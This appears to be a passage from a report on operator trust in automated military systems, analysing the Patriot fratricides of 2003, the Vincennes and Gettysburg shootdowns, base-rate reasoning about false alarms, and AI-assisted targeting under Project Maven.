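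The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The target met all the criteria and had not answered the IFF query, and the rules of engagement allowed them to fire. They launched a Patriot missile, which killed both of the Tornado's crew instantly.

It is unclear how long the crew had to decide whether to engage. The RAF board put it at about one minute, and Hawley at less than ten seconds. Neither explains the difference, and they may have measured different things, such as the time from the first track and the time from the warning. The difference matters for judging the crew, because in a minute they might have radioed the neighbouring battery to ask about friendly aircraft, while ten seconds left time for little except accepting or rejecting the system's label. The board also found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the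 Tornado as its flight path changed.

The summary also leaves some doubt about automatic mode's role. Hawley traces both shootdowns to the Army's decision to switch it on. But in the British account, the crew launched the missile after having time to decide, which sounds more like a person accepting the computer's classification than the computer firing by itself. The classification was automated either way. If the crew did authorise the shot, they made a commission error like those Skitka's students made, although the students had accurate instruments to check the computer against and the Patriot crew had very little.

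US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, as American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports. It found no negligence. The RAF board listed eight contributing factors, including the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the crew's training, the Tornado's faulty IFF and the planning of aircraft routes. The defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

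### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, named avoiding American Patriots as one of his top concerns in his last email home, according to UPI (2003). Patriots had already fired on one friendly aircraft. In another incident, a Patriot radar had mistakenly tracked an American F-16, and the pilot had fired on the radar, believing that it belonged to an enemy missile battery. The pilot made much the same mistake as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, treating a friendly system as a threat because of a signal.

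Commanders had lost some confidence in the automation too. After the Tornado's loss, they ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The computer could still track and classify targets in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley thinks the commanders wanted a second look before each shot.

On 2 April, White was flying an F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq when Patriot falsely reported a ballistic missile. Investigators later traced the false track to electromagnetic interference affecting the radars. Two batteries reported an incoming missile to their command centre, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. If interference had caused the same error in both radars, the second report was not independent confirmation of the first.

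At the battalion's command post, the tactical director, the officer in charge of the engagement, ordered the launchers brought to ready. By Hawley's account, the officer meant only to prepare to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles and the computer already had a target, so a launcher fired as soon as it became ready.

The interceptors were PAC-3s, a new type that uses its own radar to find a target in the last part of the flight and destroys the target by hitting it. One of them searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist, found White's jet, which happened to be nearby, and killed him. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew at the time that they had hit an aircraft.

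Hawley's description of the officer's intention implies a mode error like those of airline pilots, but that description may be too generous. In the summary that NBC News quotes, Central Command's investigators wrote that the command centre had to launch an interceptor quickly and ordered the battery to "launch status", which suggests that the staff may have meant to fire. If they did, the order did what they wanted, and their mistake was to believe that the missile was real.

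Central Command cleared the crew in the Tornado incident, but Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reports that investigators attributed the loss of the Navy jet at least partly to operators at two batteries. The NBC News report also has a section headed "Procedures violated". An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley accused the board of hindsight bias and objected that the crews in both incidents had done what the Army had trained them to do. White's father, who had flown in combat in Vietnam, told reporters that he did not hold the operators responsible.

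The standby order also shows why lower trust does not always make a system safer. Commanders had become more suspicious of Patriot and had added a human decision before each shot. But they had tied that decision to the launchers' status, so an order to get ready had the same effect as an order to fire. Operators needed to know this to use the safeguard properly, however much they trusted the computer.

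### Nine missiles and 41,000 sorties

In 2003, operators were right to trust Patriot to stop real ballistic missiles, which was its main job. Iraq fired nine at areas Patriot was defending, and Patriot units engaged all of them. The Defense Science Board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or casualties. The missiles were slower than the Scuds of 1991 and did not break up in flight, but the evidence was much better than in 1991 because other sensors had watched the engagements.

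The difficulty was that friendly flights far outnumbered missiles. In 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or individual flights, which is more than 4,500 for each missile. When missiles are that rare, even a small rate of false alarms produces more wrong warnings than right ones. Suppose that Patriot identifies every missile and mislabels 0.1 per cent of friendly flights as missiles. It would give nine correct warnings and 41 false ones, so only 18 per cent of its warnings would be right. The table repeats the calculation for other false-alarm rates.

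| Share of friendly flights labelled as missiles | False warnings | Share of all warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 410 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 41 | 18% |
| 0.01% | about 4 | 69% |
| 0.001% | fewer than 1 | 96% |

To be right even half the time, the system could mislabel no more than about one friendly flight in 4,600.

The same reasoning applies to IFF. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed "very poorly" and that training exercises had shown this before the war. If, for example, one friendly aircraft in 20 failed to answer, about 2,050 friendly flights in the war would not have replied, compared with nine missiles. A contact that did not reply would then have had less than one chance in 200 of being a missile, before the crew considered its speed or course. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was right to count the missing reply as part of the evidence against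 the aircraft, but it was much weaker evidence than it would have been with reliable transponders.

These sums are only illustrations. They use an invented false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent because the military has not published Patriot's real one. Sorties are also a poor measure of exposure, because some flights never came near a Patriot radar, while others passed several and could have been misread many times. The Defense Science Board estimated that about 60 batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. At 0.1 per cent, one million observations would produce 1,000 false warnings, far more than crews acted on.

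The risk of misidentification also varies between aircraft. One descending towards a battery with a dead transponder is much more likely to be mislabelled than one cruising past with its IFF working. The F/A-18 does not fit the calculation if Hawley's later account is correct. In 2007 he described the jet as misclassified, but in 2017 he wrote that Patriot had tracked a missile that wasn't there. A false track of that kind depends on interference between radars, not on the number of friendly aircraft.

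The calculation explains why a crew could have had good experience of the system and still be badly wrong about a particular warning. Crews could see that friendly aircraft greatly outnumbered missiles without knowing the exact rate. According to the RAF board, their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than Iraq's specific threats or false alarms.

Hawley's best-known figure is that 18 per cent of American Patriot engagements in the war were fratricides. Of the 11 engagements, nine were against real missiles and two destroyed friendly aircraft. This figure measures the risk given that Patriot fired. For pilots, the more natural figure is the risk per sortie, which was two aircraft lost in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. Both figures are correct, but quoting only one makes Patriot seem either very dangerous to friendly aircraft or almost perfectly safe.

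Eleven engagements are also too few for a precise estimate. If they were a random sample, the true share of fratricides could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 52 per cent. The figure excludes occasions when the system produced a false label and the crew held fire, which would show how often human supervision worked.

Patriot units engaged ten of the 11 targets as ballistic missiles, and nine of those were correctly identified. They engaged the other as an anti-radiation missile, but it was the Tornado. A single case is weak evidence of how often that label was wrong, but it fits the RAF board's criticism that the criteria were too broad. A crew could have been right to believe one of Patriot's labels and wrong to believe another on the same screen, as Lee and See would expect.

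### What changed, and what had not by 2017

First, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot crews, barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without specific approval from its controllers. This protected aircraft, but a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for anyone to ask permission. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot had to stop, so the rule was never tested. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

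Some of the remedies had nothing to do with crews' trust. The RAF's senior commander recommended that every aircraft check its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board wanted the Pentagon to repair Mode 4, create safe corridors for returning aircraft and share radar data more widely, so that a battery would no longer be "very much alone". The board also recommended giving operators more control over Patriot and training them on confusing scenarios that included surprises.

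The Army accepted that the system is not always right, which Hawley considers perhaps the most important change. It added more oversight to firing decisions. Instructors began using incidents like those of 2003 and teaching trainees how to question the system's classifications. The Army also tried out a larger command post at battalion level, where more people with a better picture of the airspace would decide whether to fire, instead of two people in a van.

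A field test in 2006 was much less encouraging. Hawley's team followed a unit as it trained on new software designed to correct the problems of 2003. The unit completed its training events but didn't reach the standards that the training was supposed to produce. In the test, simulated fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still far too common. Army evaluators concluded that the new version required more of operators than the Army's training standard prepared them for.

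The request to release the software mostly omitted these problems. Hawley attributes this partly to the Army's rules. A programme manager must produce a plan to correct faulty equipment, but the evaluators could not make the commands responsible for training produce a plan to correct faulty training. Changing the software was therefore easier than changing how soldiers were trained to use it.

Eleven years later, Hawley thought that the Army had only partly corrected the deficiencies. Courses were not much longer, and most of the new material had been added to existing courses. Soldiers still moved to other posts before they became truly proficient at managing an air battle. A crew taught that Patriot can be wrong will be more willing to doubt it, but crews need experience to decide which warnings to doubt, and the Army was still not giving them enough.

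Hawley is well informed but not neutral. He warned the Army in 1992, led the later research and recommended many of the reforms whose absence he criticised. The test results support him, but the public versions give no error rates, so they do not show whether crews made such mistakes less often in 2017 than in 2003. His assessment is also nearly ten years old, so it is weak evidence about today's Patriot crews.

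## Aegis: two ships that misread the aircraft in front of them

In the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, crews acted on false information from their computers. On 3 July 1988 the computer aboard the cruiser USS Vincennes tracked Iran Air Flight 655 correctly, but the crew believed the airliner was an F-14 fighter descending towards them and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. On 22 December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, fired at two American jets that were coming in to land on an aircraft carrier. Some of the equipment that should have identified the jets was failing, and the watch crew did not know.

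### What Aegis does and what its crew decides

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry into the airliner's loss. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains his findings, a detailed timeline and comments from senior commanders. It also describes how Aegis worked at the time.

Aegis connects a long-range radar, SPY-1, to computers that record each track and to the ship's missile controls. It can follow many aircraft at once and share their tracks with other ships. In 1988 it could not tell one type of aircraft from another. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the Navy had never advertised that it could and that the decision was "still a matter for human judgment".

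The crew use Aegis from the combat information centre, a room of consoles and screens. An operator can select, or "hook", a track to see its number, identity, course, speed, altitude, range and IFF replies on a small read-out. On Vincennes, four large screens showed the captain and senior officers the wider picture as symbols on a map. These screens could display a track's course and speed but not its current altitude. Operators passed much of the remaining information by voice over shared internal circuits.

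Before an engagement, the crew set rules, known as doctrine, for what Aegis may do by itself. Under the rules set on Vincennes, Aegis sent IFF queries once a minute to tracks more than five nautical miles away. It would also label an unidentified track "assumed enemy" if it was at least 30 miles away, above 55,000 feet and flying at 1,150 to 2,200 knots. No airliner of the Airbus's type flies that high or that fast, so this rule played no part in what followed. The ship's one working close-in gun, a last defence against missiles, was in automatic mode, but the crew had set it to hold fire.

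Aegis had other rules for alerting operators to aircraft approaching within certain distances, including the band from 30 to 15 miles. Flight 655 flew through that band, but the investigators found that no target had set off an alert. The public version of their report doesn't explain why.

### Seven minutes aboard Vincennes

Vincennes was in the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War, as part of an American force protecting oil tankers. On the morning of 3 July its captain, Will Rogers, was fighting a gun battle with small Iranian boats. One of the ship's two main guns jammed, so the ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other pointed at the boats. The turn threw books and loose equipment to the floor of the combat information centre.

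Intelligence reports had warned of an Iranian attack over the American holiday weekend. Iran had also moved at least one F-14 to Bandar Abbas, an airport shared by military and civilian aircraft. Flight 655 took off from there for Dubai during the battle. The table gives its progress, with times in UTC and distances in nautical miles.

| Time | Distance from ship | Altitude recorded by Aegis | What happened aboard Vincennes |
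|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles | 900 ft | Radar detected the aircraft, and an operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles | 6,160 ft | An operator reported a military IFF code and a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 28 miles | about 7,000 ft | The ship told its commanders that it would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away |
| 06:52 | 20 miles | about 10,000 ft | Rogers held fire, and warnings continued |
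| 06:53 | 16 miles | 11,230 ft | Shortly afterwards, an operator began telling Rogers's team that the aircraft was descending |
| 06:54:05 | about 12 miles | about 12,400 ft | Rogers turned the firing key |
| 06:54:22 | 10 miles | 12,950 ft | The first missile launched |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles | 13,500 ft | The missile hit |

Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and the boats took up much of his attention. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, said Rogers had less than a minute to make the final decision. Rogers wanted to fire before the aircraft came much closer than ten miles, partly because the ship's missiles were less likely to hit at shorter range.

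Aegis did not launch the missiles by itself. In the last two minutes, one operator tried more than 20 times to have it assign a radar to guide them. The system rejected the requests because the officer coordinating the ship's air defence had not completed the authorisation. That officer repeatedly pressed buttons in the wrong order, and pressed the correct one three seconds after Rogers had turned the key. Such errors would not have delayed a shot by Patriot in automatic mode. They did delay the launch on Vincennes, but nobody used that time to check the target again.

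The crew may have partly caused the gun battle that put them under pressure. Crowe blamed Iran for starting it, but David Evans, a retired Marine officer, disputes this. In *USS Vincennes Case Study*, he writes that Aegis data show the boats turning towards the cruiser only after Rogers had received permission to fire, although Rogers had already described them as closing in. Evans also notes that Vincennes had entered Iranian waters. If Evans is right, the crew had already misreported Aegis data once that morning, a few minutes before the airliner took off.

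### How the airliner acquired a military code

Aircraft can answer IFF queries in several modes. Civilian and military aircraft both use Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. Flight 655 replied in Mode III with the code 6760 from take-off until the missile hit. But at about 06:50 the operator responsible for identification saw a Mode II reply with the code 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s.

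The operator saw the reply on a separate IFF unit, which received replies from a distance the operator set, called the range gate. When the airliner left Bandar Abbas, the operator selected it on the radar screen and set the gate on the airport. The selection followed the airliner as it flew towards the ship, but the gate stayed on the airport for almost 90 seconds. The weather that day was also carrying radio signals near the surface unusually far. The ship could therefore have received a reply from a military aircraft on the ground, and the operator could have mistaken it for the airliner's.

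If so, the code was genuine but came from another aircraft. Aegis never attached it to the airliner's track. The tactical information coordinator, an enlisted operator who relayed air reports to senior officers, queried the aircraft again and received only a Mode III reply. That should have raised doubts, but it did not rule out a fighter, because Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III. The coordinator kept reporting an F-14, and another operator put an "F-14" tag on the track on the large screens. Officers who trusted the screens then had a reason to believe that the airliner was an F-14.

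An F-14 was a plausible guess. The odds at Bandar Abbas that morning were much closer to even than those facing Patriot crews in 2003. The airport had only one civilian departure scheduled before noon, Flight 655, and it left 27 minutes late. Iranian F-14s had flown a patrol from the airport on each of the previous eight days. On three of the last four days, the patrol began at about 07:00, 13 minutes after Flight 655's takeoff time that morning. These figures do not make an attack likely, however, since none of the eight patrols had attacked a ship.

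The crew also gave weight to the aircraft's failure to answer warnings. The two American ships sent these on a military emergency frequency and a civilian one. A briefing for ships arriving in the Gulf had said that neither Iranian military pilots nor airliners would answer on the military frequency, so silence there could not distinguish them. The airliner's pilots could have answered on the civilian frequency, but they were busy climbing and talking to air traffic control, and Fogarty thought they probably were not listening to it. If they were, they may not have known that the warnings were meant for them. Evans writes that only one warning, sent by another ship about 40 seconds before the launch, was clear enough to identify their aircraft.

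The Vincennes crew had little experience of telling airliners from enemy aircraft. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the force had challenged 150 aircraft, only two of which were commercial. Vincennes had also left for the Gulf at a few days' notice and missed two of the usual exercises. In an exercise in May, its crew had to pick out attackers among ordinary air traffic, but they relied mainly on encrypted Mode IV replies, which identify friendly aircraft but don't distinguish airliners from enemies.

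### A climbing aircraft reported as descending

The computer tapes recorded the airliner climbing steadily from take-off until the missile hit. The airliner's IFF transponder and the frigate USS Sides, 18 miles away, also reported the climb. The table compares what Aegis recorded with what crew members reported or remembered.

| | Recorded by Aegis | Reported or remembered by the crew |
|---|---|---|
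| Altitude near launch | 12,950 ft and climbing | About 6,000–8,000 ft and descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| IFF | Mode III, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100, and Mode III, code 6675 |
| Route | Inside a 20-mile-wide airway, 3.4 miles from its centre | Off the usual route and turning to attack |

Senior officials repeated some of these errors in public. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first told reporters that the plane had been diving at 7,000 to 9,000 feet, outside its normal air corridor and at more than 500 miles an hour.

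Rogers's team received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. The coordinator then began to report, once a mile by his own account, that it was descending. Three other crew members supported him, although Crowe doubted that they had all concluded this independently. The Navy does not appear to have recorded the internal circuit they used, so the investigators had to rely largely on testimony to establish who said what.

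A Navy psychiatrist and a Navy physiologist suggested "scenario fulfilment" as an explanation, meaning that the coordinator was so convinced an F-14 was attacking that he unconsciously distorted the data to fit. He was tired and in combat for the first time, and by the end he was shouting. He also thought the officer coordinating air defence was weak, and had begun to take the lead himself.

A simpler explanation is that someone confused altitude with distance. The distance to an approaching aircraft falls with every report, even if the aircraft is climbing. Fogarty thought the coordinator might have read out only distances, which others took for altitudes, or might have looked at the wrong number on his read-out. Neither error would require anyone to distort anything, and both fit the timing, since the mistake began when the coordinator started calling out the distance at every opportunity.

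Rogers favoured a third explanation, involving the airliner's track number. Vincennes first tracked the aircraft as 4474, while Sides tracked it as 4131. The two ships shared their tracks over a data network, and Aegis correctly matched both numbers to the same aircraft, keeping 4131 and dropping 4474. About three minutes later, the British warship HMS Manchester used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles away. A sailor who still thought of the approaching aircraft as 4474 could therefore have called up details of the wrong one.

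Some evidence supports this. At 06:52 one operator on Vincennes selected the new track 4474 for five seconds. Its speed was 448 knots, close to the 445 knots the crew later reported for the airliner. Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, compared the recorded data with the crew's recollections and agreed with Rogers. Dotterway concluded that the crew had failed to tell two aircraft apart and that stress mattered less than the Navy believed.

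Fogarty had ruled out a mix-up on the network because it never gave the number 4131 to two objects at once, but someone could still have asked about 4474. That would explain the speed, but it would explain the descent only if the distant aircraft was also descending, which the published timeline does not show. Investigators could not tell which track Rogers and his advisers had selected, because they could not recover that information from the display system.

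The crew's memories are also unreliable. Several people recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, and one said he had not been able to get it out of his mind. The airliner passed through that altitude as it fell toward the sea, 33 seconds after the missile hit. Fogarty used this to explain one controller's recollection. It may explain others, but it cannot explain reports before the launch that the aircraft was descending.

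Senior officers disagreed about how much those reports mattered. Crist thought the last one might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still attack. While the altitudes reaching him were still correct, Rogers had announced that he would fire at 20 miles, so he already believed that he faced a hostile F-14. He then held off, partly because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft. A report that the aircraft was diving could well have overcome his remaining doubt.

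### Whether the crew ignored a correct machine

After the findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* gave what became the common summary, that Aegis had worked and overwrought sailors had misread it. Fogarty's report gives this some support, as he found that Aegis had functioned as designed and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on its data. Crist was especially critical of Rogers's chief adviser on air defence, who told Rogers as a fact that the aircraft was descending. A quick look at the read-out in front of the adviser would have shown that it was not.

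The summary is still misleading about the display. The large screens did not show altitude. The small read-outs gave it as a number, so an operator had to compare readings taken at different times to see whether the aircraft was climbing. In the 22 seconds before launch, the aircraft gained 580 feet. At the rate of descent the coordinator was reporting, 1,000 feet per mile, it would have lost about 2,000. An operator could have noticed so large a difference, but only by remembering the earlier number. Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider putting altitude on the large screens, and Crowe suggested adding "ascending" or "descending". Aegis also drew the 20-mile-wide airway as a single line, so an aircraft three miles from the centre could easily seem off course.

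Aegis accurately tracked where the airliner was and how it was moving, but the identity it displayed was the crew's guess. Commanders had ordered ships to label every track that originated in Iran as "unknown, assumed enemy", and an operator did so as soon as the airliner reached the sea. Another operator attached the military code to it, and a third added the F-14 tag. Crist later ordered changes to the guidance on labelling Iranian tracks.

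The officers probably did not distrust Aegis either. Nothing in the inquiry suggests that they looked at a correct altitude and decided it was wrong. They trusted the people who read the system for them. The air-defence adviser testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Rogers usually did not use his own read-out, because he thought his operators were better trained to use the system. Crowe defended this reliance, arguing that a captain in combat cannot check every report himself.

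That is reasonable if someone else does the checking, but Rogers had made this less likely by moving his best air-warfare officer to the seat beside him, to advise him and handle reports to headquarters. This left an inexperienced officer coordinating the ship's air defence. Crist thought the change had in effect removed a second check on the operators' reports, although he did not think Rogers could have foreseen this.

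At 06:51 one officer, who had watched the aircraft climb, jumped up and told Rogers that it might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this, but nobody followed up.

Aboard Sides, Captain David Carlson judged that the same aircraft was not a threat. He told Evans that it was climbing, slow and sending out no radar signals, and that Iranian F-14s had never attacked ships. When Rogers announced that he would fire, Carlson went through his reasoning again. He wondered whether the Aegis cruiser had information that he lacked, and did not challenge the decision. Some of his crew had recognised the IFF code as a civilian flight's, but he learned this only after the launch.

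Carlson's account is the clearest evidence from the incident that someone trusted Aegis too much, although he was on another ship and also trusted the Aegis ship's captain and intelligence team. His decision was easier because the aircraft was not heading for him, and he gave this account after he knew the outcome. Still, Fogarty's inquiry had already recorded that Carlson considered the aircraft harmless. Carlson also thought it was an F-14, so an officer could misidentify the aircraft and still see no reason to shoot.

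Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Nobody was disciplined. Crist had issued one administrative censure, but Carlucci ordered it withdrawn, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's copy of the endorsements.

### Gettysburg fires at its own side's jets

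Gettysburg was responsible for air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and the ships around it. In December 2024 the group was in the Red Sea, fighting the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen that was firing drones and missiles at ships. The Navy released its investigation a year later, with names and punishments blacked out. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives the fullest account of the investigation.

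The group launched strikes on Yemen on the evening of 21 December. The Houthis replied with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected, so commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships. The reassignment surprised Gettysburg's captain, who called his superiors to object, according to Air Force Times. Gettysburg's crew had not helped plan the strikes, and members of its watch team did not understand when the aircraft would leave, how they would return or how the Houthis might respond.

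The crew's two main electronic ways to recognise friendly jets were IFF and Link 16, a data network on which ships and aircraft share tracks and report their own positions. Both had been unreliable for weeks, and Link 16 had failed for about three hours that evening. The IFF display sometimes showed old data, failed to show replies in Mode 5 (the current encrypted military mode), or did not match replies to their tracks.

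Other sources of information were weaker than usual. Because a helicopter was landing on Gettysburg, the crew had to reduce the coverage of the ship's SPY-1 radar until shortly before they fired the missiles. The radar aircraft overhead had a fault, and a new team was taking over in the combat information centre. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know the IFF system was malfunctioning.

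Gettysburg's crew thought that all friendly aircraft had landed. Two F/A-18s returning to the carrier appeared on the ship's screens as unknown, and the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. At about 23:25 UTC, already 22 December in the Red Sea, Gettysburg fired at both. The crew of the first jet saw the missile turn towards them, ejected just before it hit, and survived. The crew of the second accelerated with their afterburners, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. Gettysburg had also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

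Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. The officer running the strike group's watch took almost five minutes to order a ceasefire, and the crew of the cruiser Gettysburg missed or ignored other calls to stop. The pilots were in the best position to correct the mistake because they could see the missiles, but they had no quick way to change what the crew believed.

### Acting on a degraded picture

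The officers on Vincennes had accurate data available but believed their colleagues' mistaken reports. On Gettysburg, the operators had an incomplete picture from the system and acted on it because they did not know it was incomplete. The investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. Checking the read-out more carefully would have corrected the error about the airliner's altitude on Vincennes, but it would have been less help on Gettysburg in finding an IFF reply that Aegis had failed to display.

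As with Patriot, a missing IFF reply was weaker evidence of an enemy if friendly aircraft often seemed not to answer. The table shows how likely a track without a reply is to be friendly, assuming that friendly jets and enemy missiles approach a ship in equal numbers and that missiles never produce a valid reply.

| Share of friendly jets whose replies don't appear | Chance that a track with no reply is friendly |
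|---|---|
| 1% | 1% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 50% |

These numbers are invented, but they show why the watch team needed to know about the fault. An operator who believes that the system misses one friendly jet in 100 will treat a missing reply as almost conclusive evidence of an enemy. But if the system has stopped showing replies, a missing reply is no evidence of an enemy. The Patriot crew in 2003 could not have checked the Tornado's transponder, but the fault in Gettysburg's case was aboard the ship, and several of its sailors told investigators that the IFF system often failed.

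The problem was therefore more that those who knew about IFF's faults had not told the people who needed to know than that the crew as a whole trusted it too much. Sailors had also not properly reported the failures up the chain of command, which made senior officers less likely to act on them.

Besides IFF, the crew had "multiple data points" that the investigators found should have shown that the jets were friendly. If the crew had understood the flight plan better, they would have expected aircraft to be returning to the carrier. But Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) adds that a ten-day exercise for the whole group had shrunk to two days because of a shortage of refuelling ships.

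### Blame and repairs

The investigators held Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, responsible. They found that his decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him, and that he could have understood and reduced the problems with the equipment and the crew's skills. They also wrote that he had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. The Navy relieved Hodges of command in January 2025. It did not relieve Rogers after the Vincennes inquiry, which judged his decision prudent on the information he received.

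The investigators blamed others besides Hodges, concluding that people at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the combined risk from the group's faulty equipment and limited proficiency.

Public summaries differ on how much the equipment contributed. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) mentions too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup" (speaking up strongly enough to stop a mistake), but not IFF or Link 16. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, but the same article lists the IFF malfunction among the reasons the jets appeared as unknown. The investigators' findings, as quoted by TWZ, include the faulty IFF and Link 16 among the circumstances that made the decision to fire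 imprudent.

Navy officers told reporters that the IFF fault was not confined to Gettysburg or to cruisers. One said it was "across the board" and that the Navy had worked with contractors to correct the software. By December 2025 the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis since the shootdown, and had started 15 training initiatives. The repairs should make missing replies less common, but watch teams will still need to be told when the system has failed so that they can interpret the ones that occur.

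## Intelligence analysts and AI-generated targets

An intelligence analyst who approves a target proposed by an AI system may never learn whether the proposal was right. By contrast, when Patriot or Aegis shot down the wrong aircraft, people soon knew it was missing, and investigators could compare the crew's beliefs with recorded tracks. Researchers have rarely asked analysts how much they trust these AI systems, and governments publish very little about how often the systems are wrong.

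### What practitioners say

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 national security practitioners by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. The survey ran from 30 April to 15 July 2026. Of the respondents, 87 per cent had served in the US government, and the median respondent had ten years' experience there. They ranked AI that speeds up decisions beyond human command as the top military risk, but put decision support and cyber defence among the largest opportunities.

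Almost all respondents (96 per cent) said that a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Seventy per cent supported a ban on autonomous military action, but only 56 per cent supported a ban on lethal autonomy without human authorisation. Lethal action is one kind of military action, so the wording probably affected the answers. Respondents with nuclear expertise tended to oppose putting AI into nuclear command and control, and feared an accident more than a deliberate act by an enemy.

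The institute recruited people through professional networks and participants' suggestions, and about a third of the 350 people it invited completed the survey. The Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree it can be built safely, supported the work. People already worried about AI may have been more likely to reply.

Most of the respondents were also not people who check targets. In *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026), the institute's chief executive describes a group that included former under secretaries, retired generals and former White House security staff. All of them answered the questions on warfare, whatever their speciality. Their answers are good evidence of what worries senior officials, but they don't measure how much a working analyst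 trusts a particular system.

There is little evidence from working analysts. Kahn and colleagues say there is limited research on how militaries actually interact with AI. The experiments on wrong advice in earlier sections used students, cadets, civilians and pilots. Analysts might do better than these groups because weighing doubtful sources is their job, or worse if they have to get through hundreds of similar items in a shift.

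### From sensor data to a nomination

The Pentagon began Project Maven, the origin of today's Maven Smart System, in 2017. At the time, analysts typically spent 16-hour days watching drone video for small anomalies, according to congressional testimony by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). Maven's engineers wanted software to scan the video and alert an analyst when something of interest appeared.

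The first step is detection. Engineers train a computer-vision model on many images and hours of video until it can pick out objects such as vehicles. In a typical detector, the model gives each possible object a score, and the analyst sees only those above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off shows the analyst more of the tanks that are present, but also more tractors mistaken for tanks.

The software then combines detections with other information. In the war with Iran, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. A detection shows only that an object is present, so analysts need other evidence to decide whether a truck belongs to an armed group or whether civilians are in it. Air-defence crews face the same problem when they have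 classified an aircraft but not identified whose it is.

Staff or software use the combined picture to rank possible targets and nominate some, meaning they propose attacking a particular place, object or person. Maven also identified the friendly unit best placed to strike and suggested the direction of attack and the munitions. A person then approves or rejects the plan. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes staff planning strikes by clicking, dragging and dropping in a single program.

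The nomination depends on many choices made before approval, including the detector's cut-off and the age of the database record. An analyst can examine the final proposal carefully and still miss a mistake in one of them. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) questions whether someone who approves only the final output has meaningful control.

Accounts differ on how much of this work language models do. The New York Times (2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but did not directly create targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the war's first day. The accounts may differ partly because they define creating a target differently. An officer who turns a suggested point of interest into a target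 has formally created it, even if the software did most of the work of finding it.

### Accuracy, speed and staffing

In early testing, human analysts correctly identified tanks 84 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for Maven, according to Just Security. Maven's accuracy fell to 30 per cent in snow. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, and his co-author describe this kind of brittleness in the foreword to the practitioner survey, writing that algorithms fail where the data is "dirtiest" and the stakes are highest.

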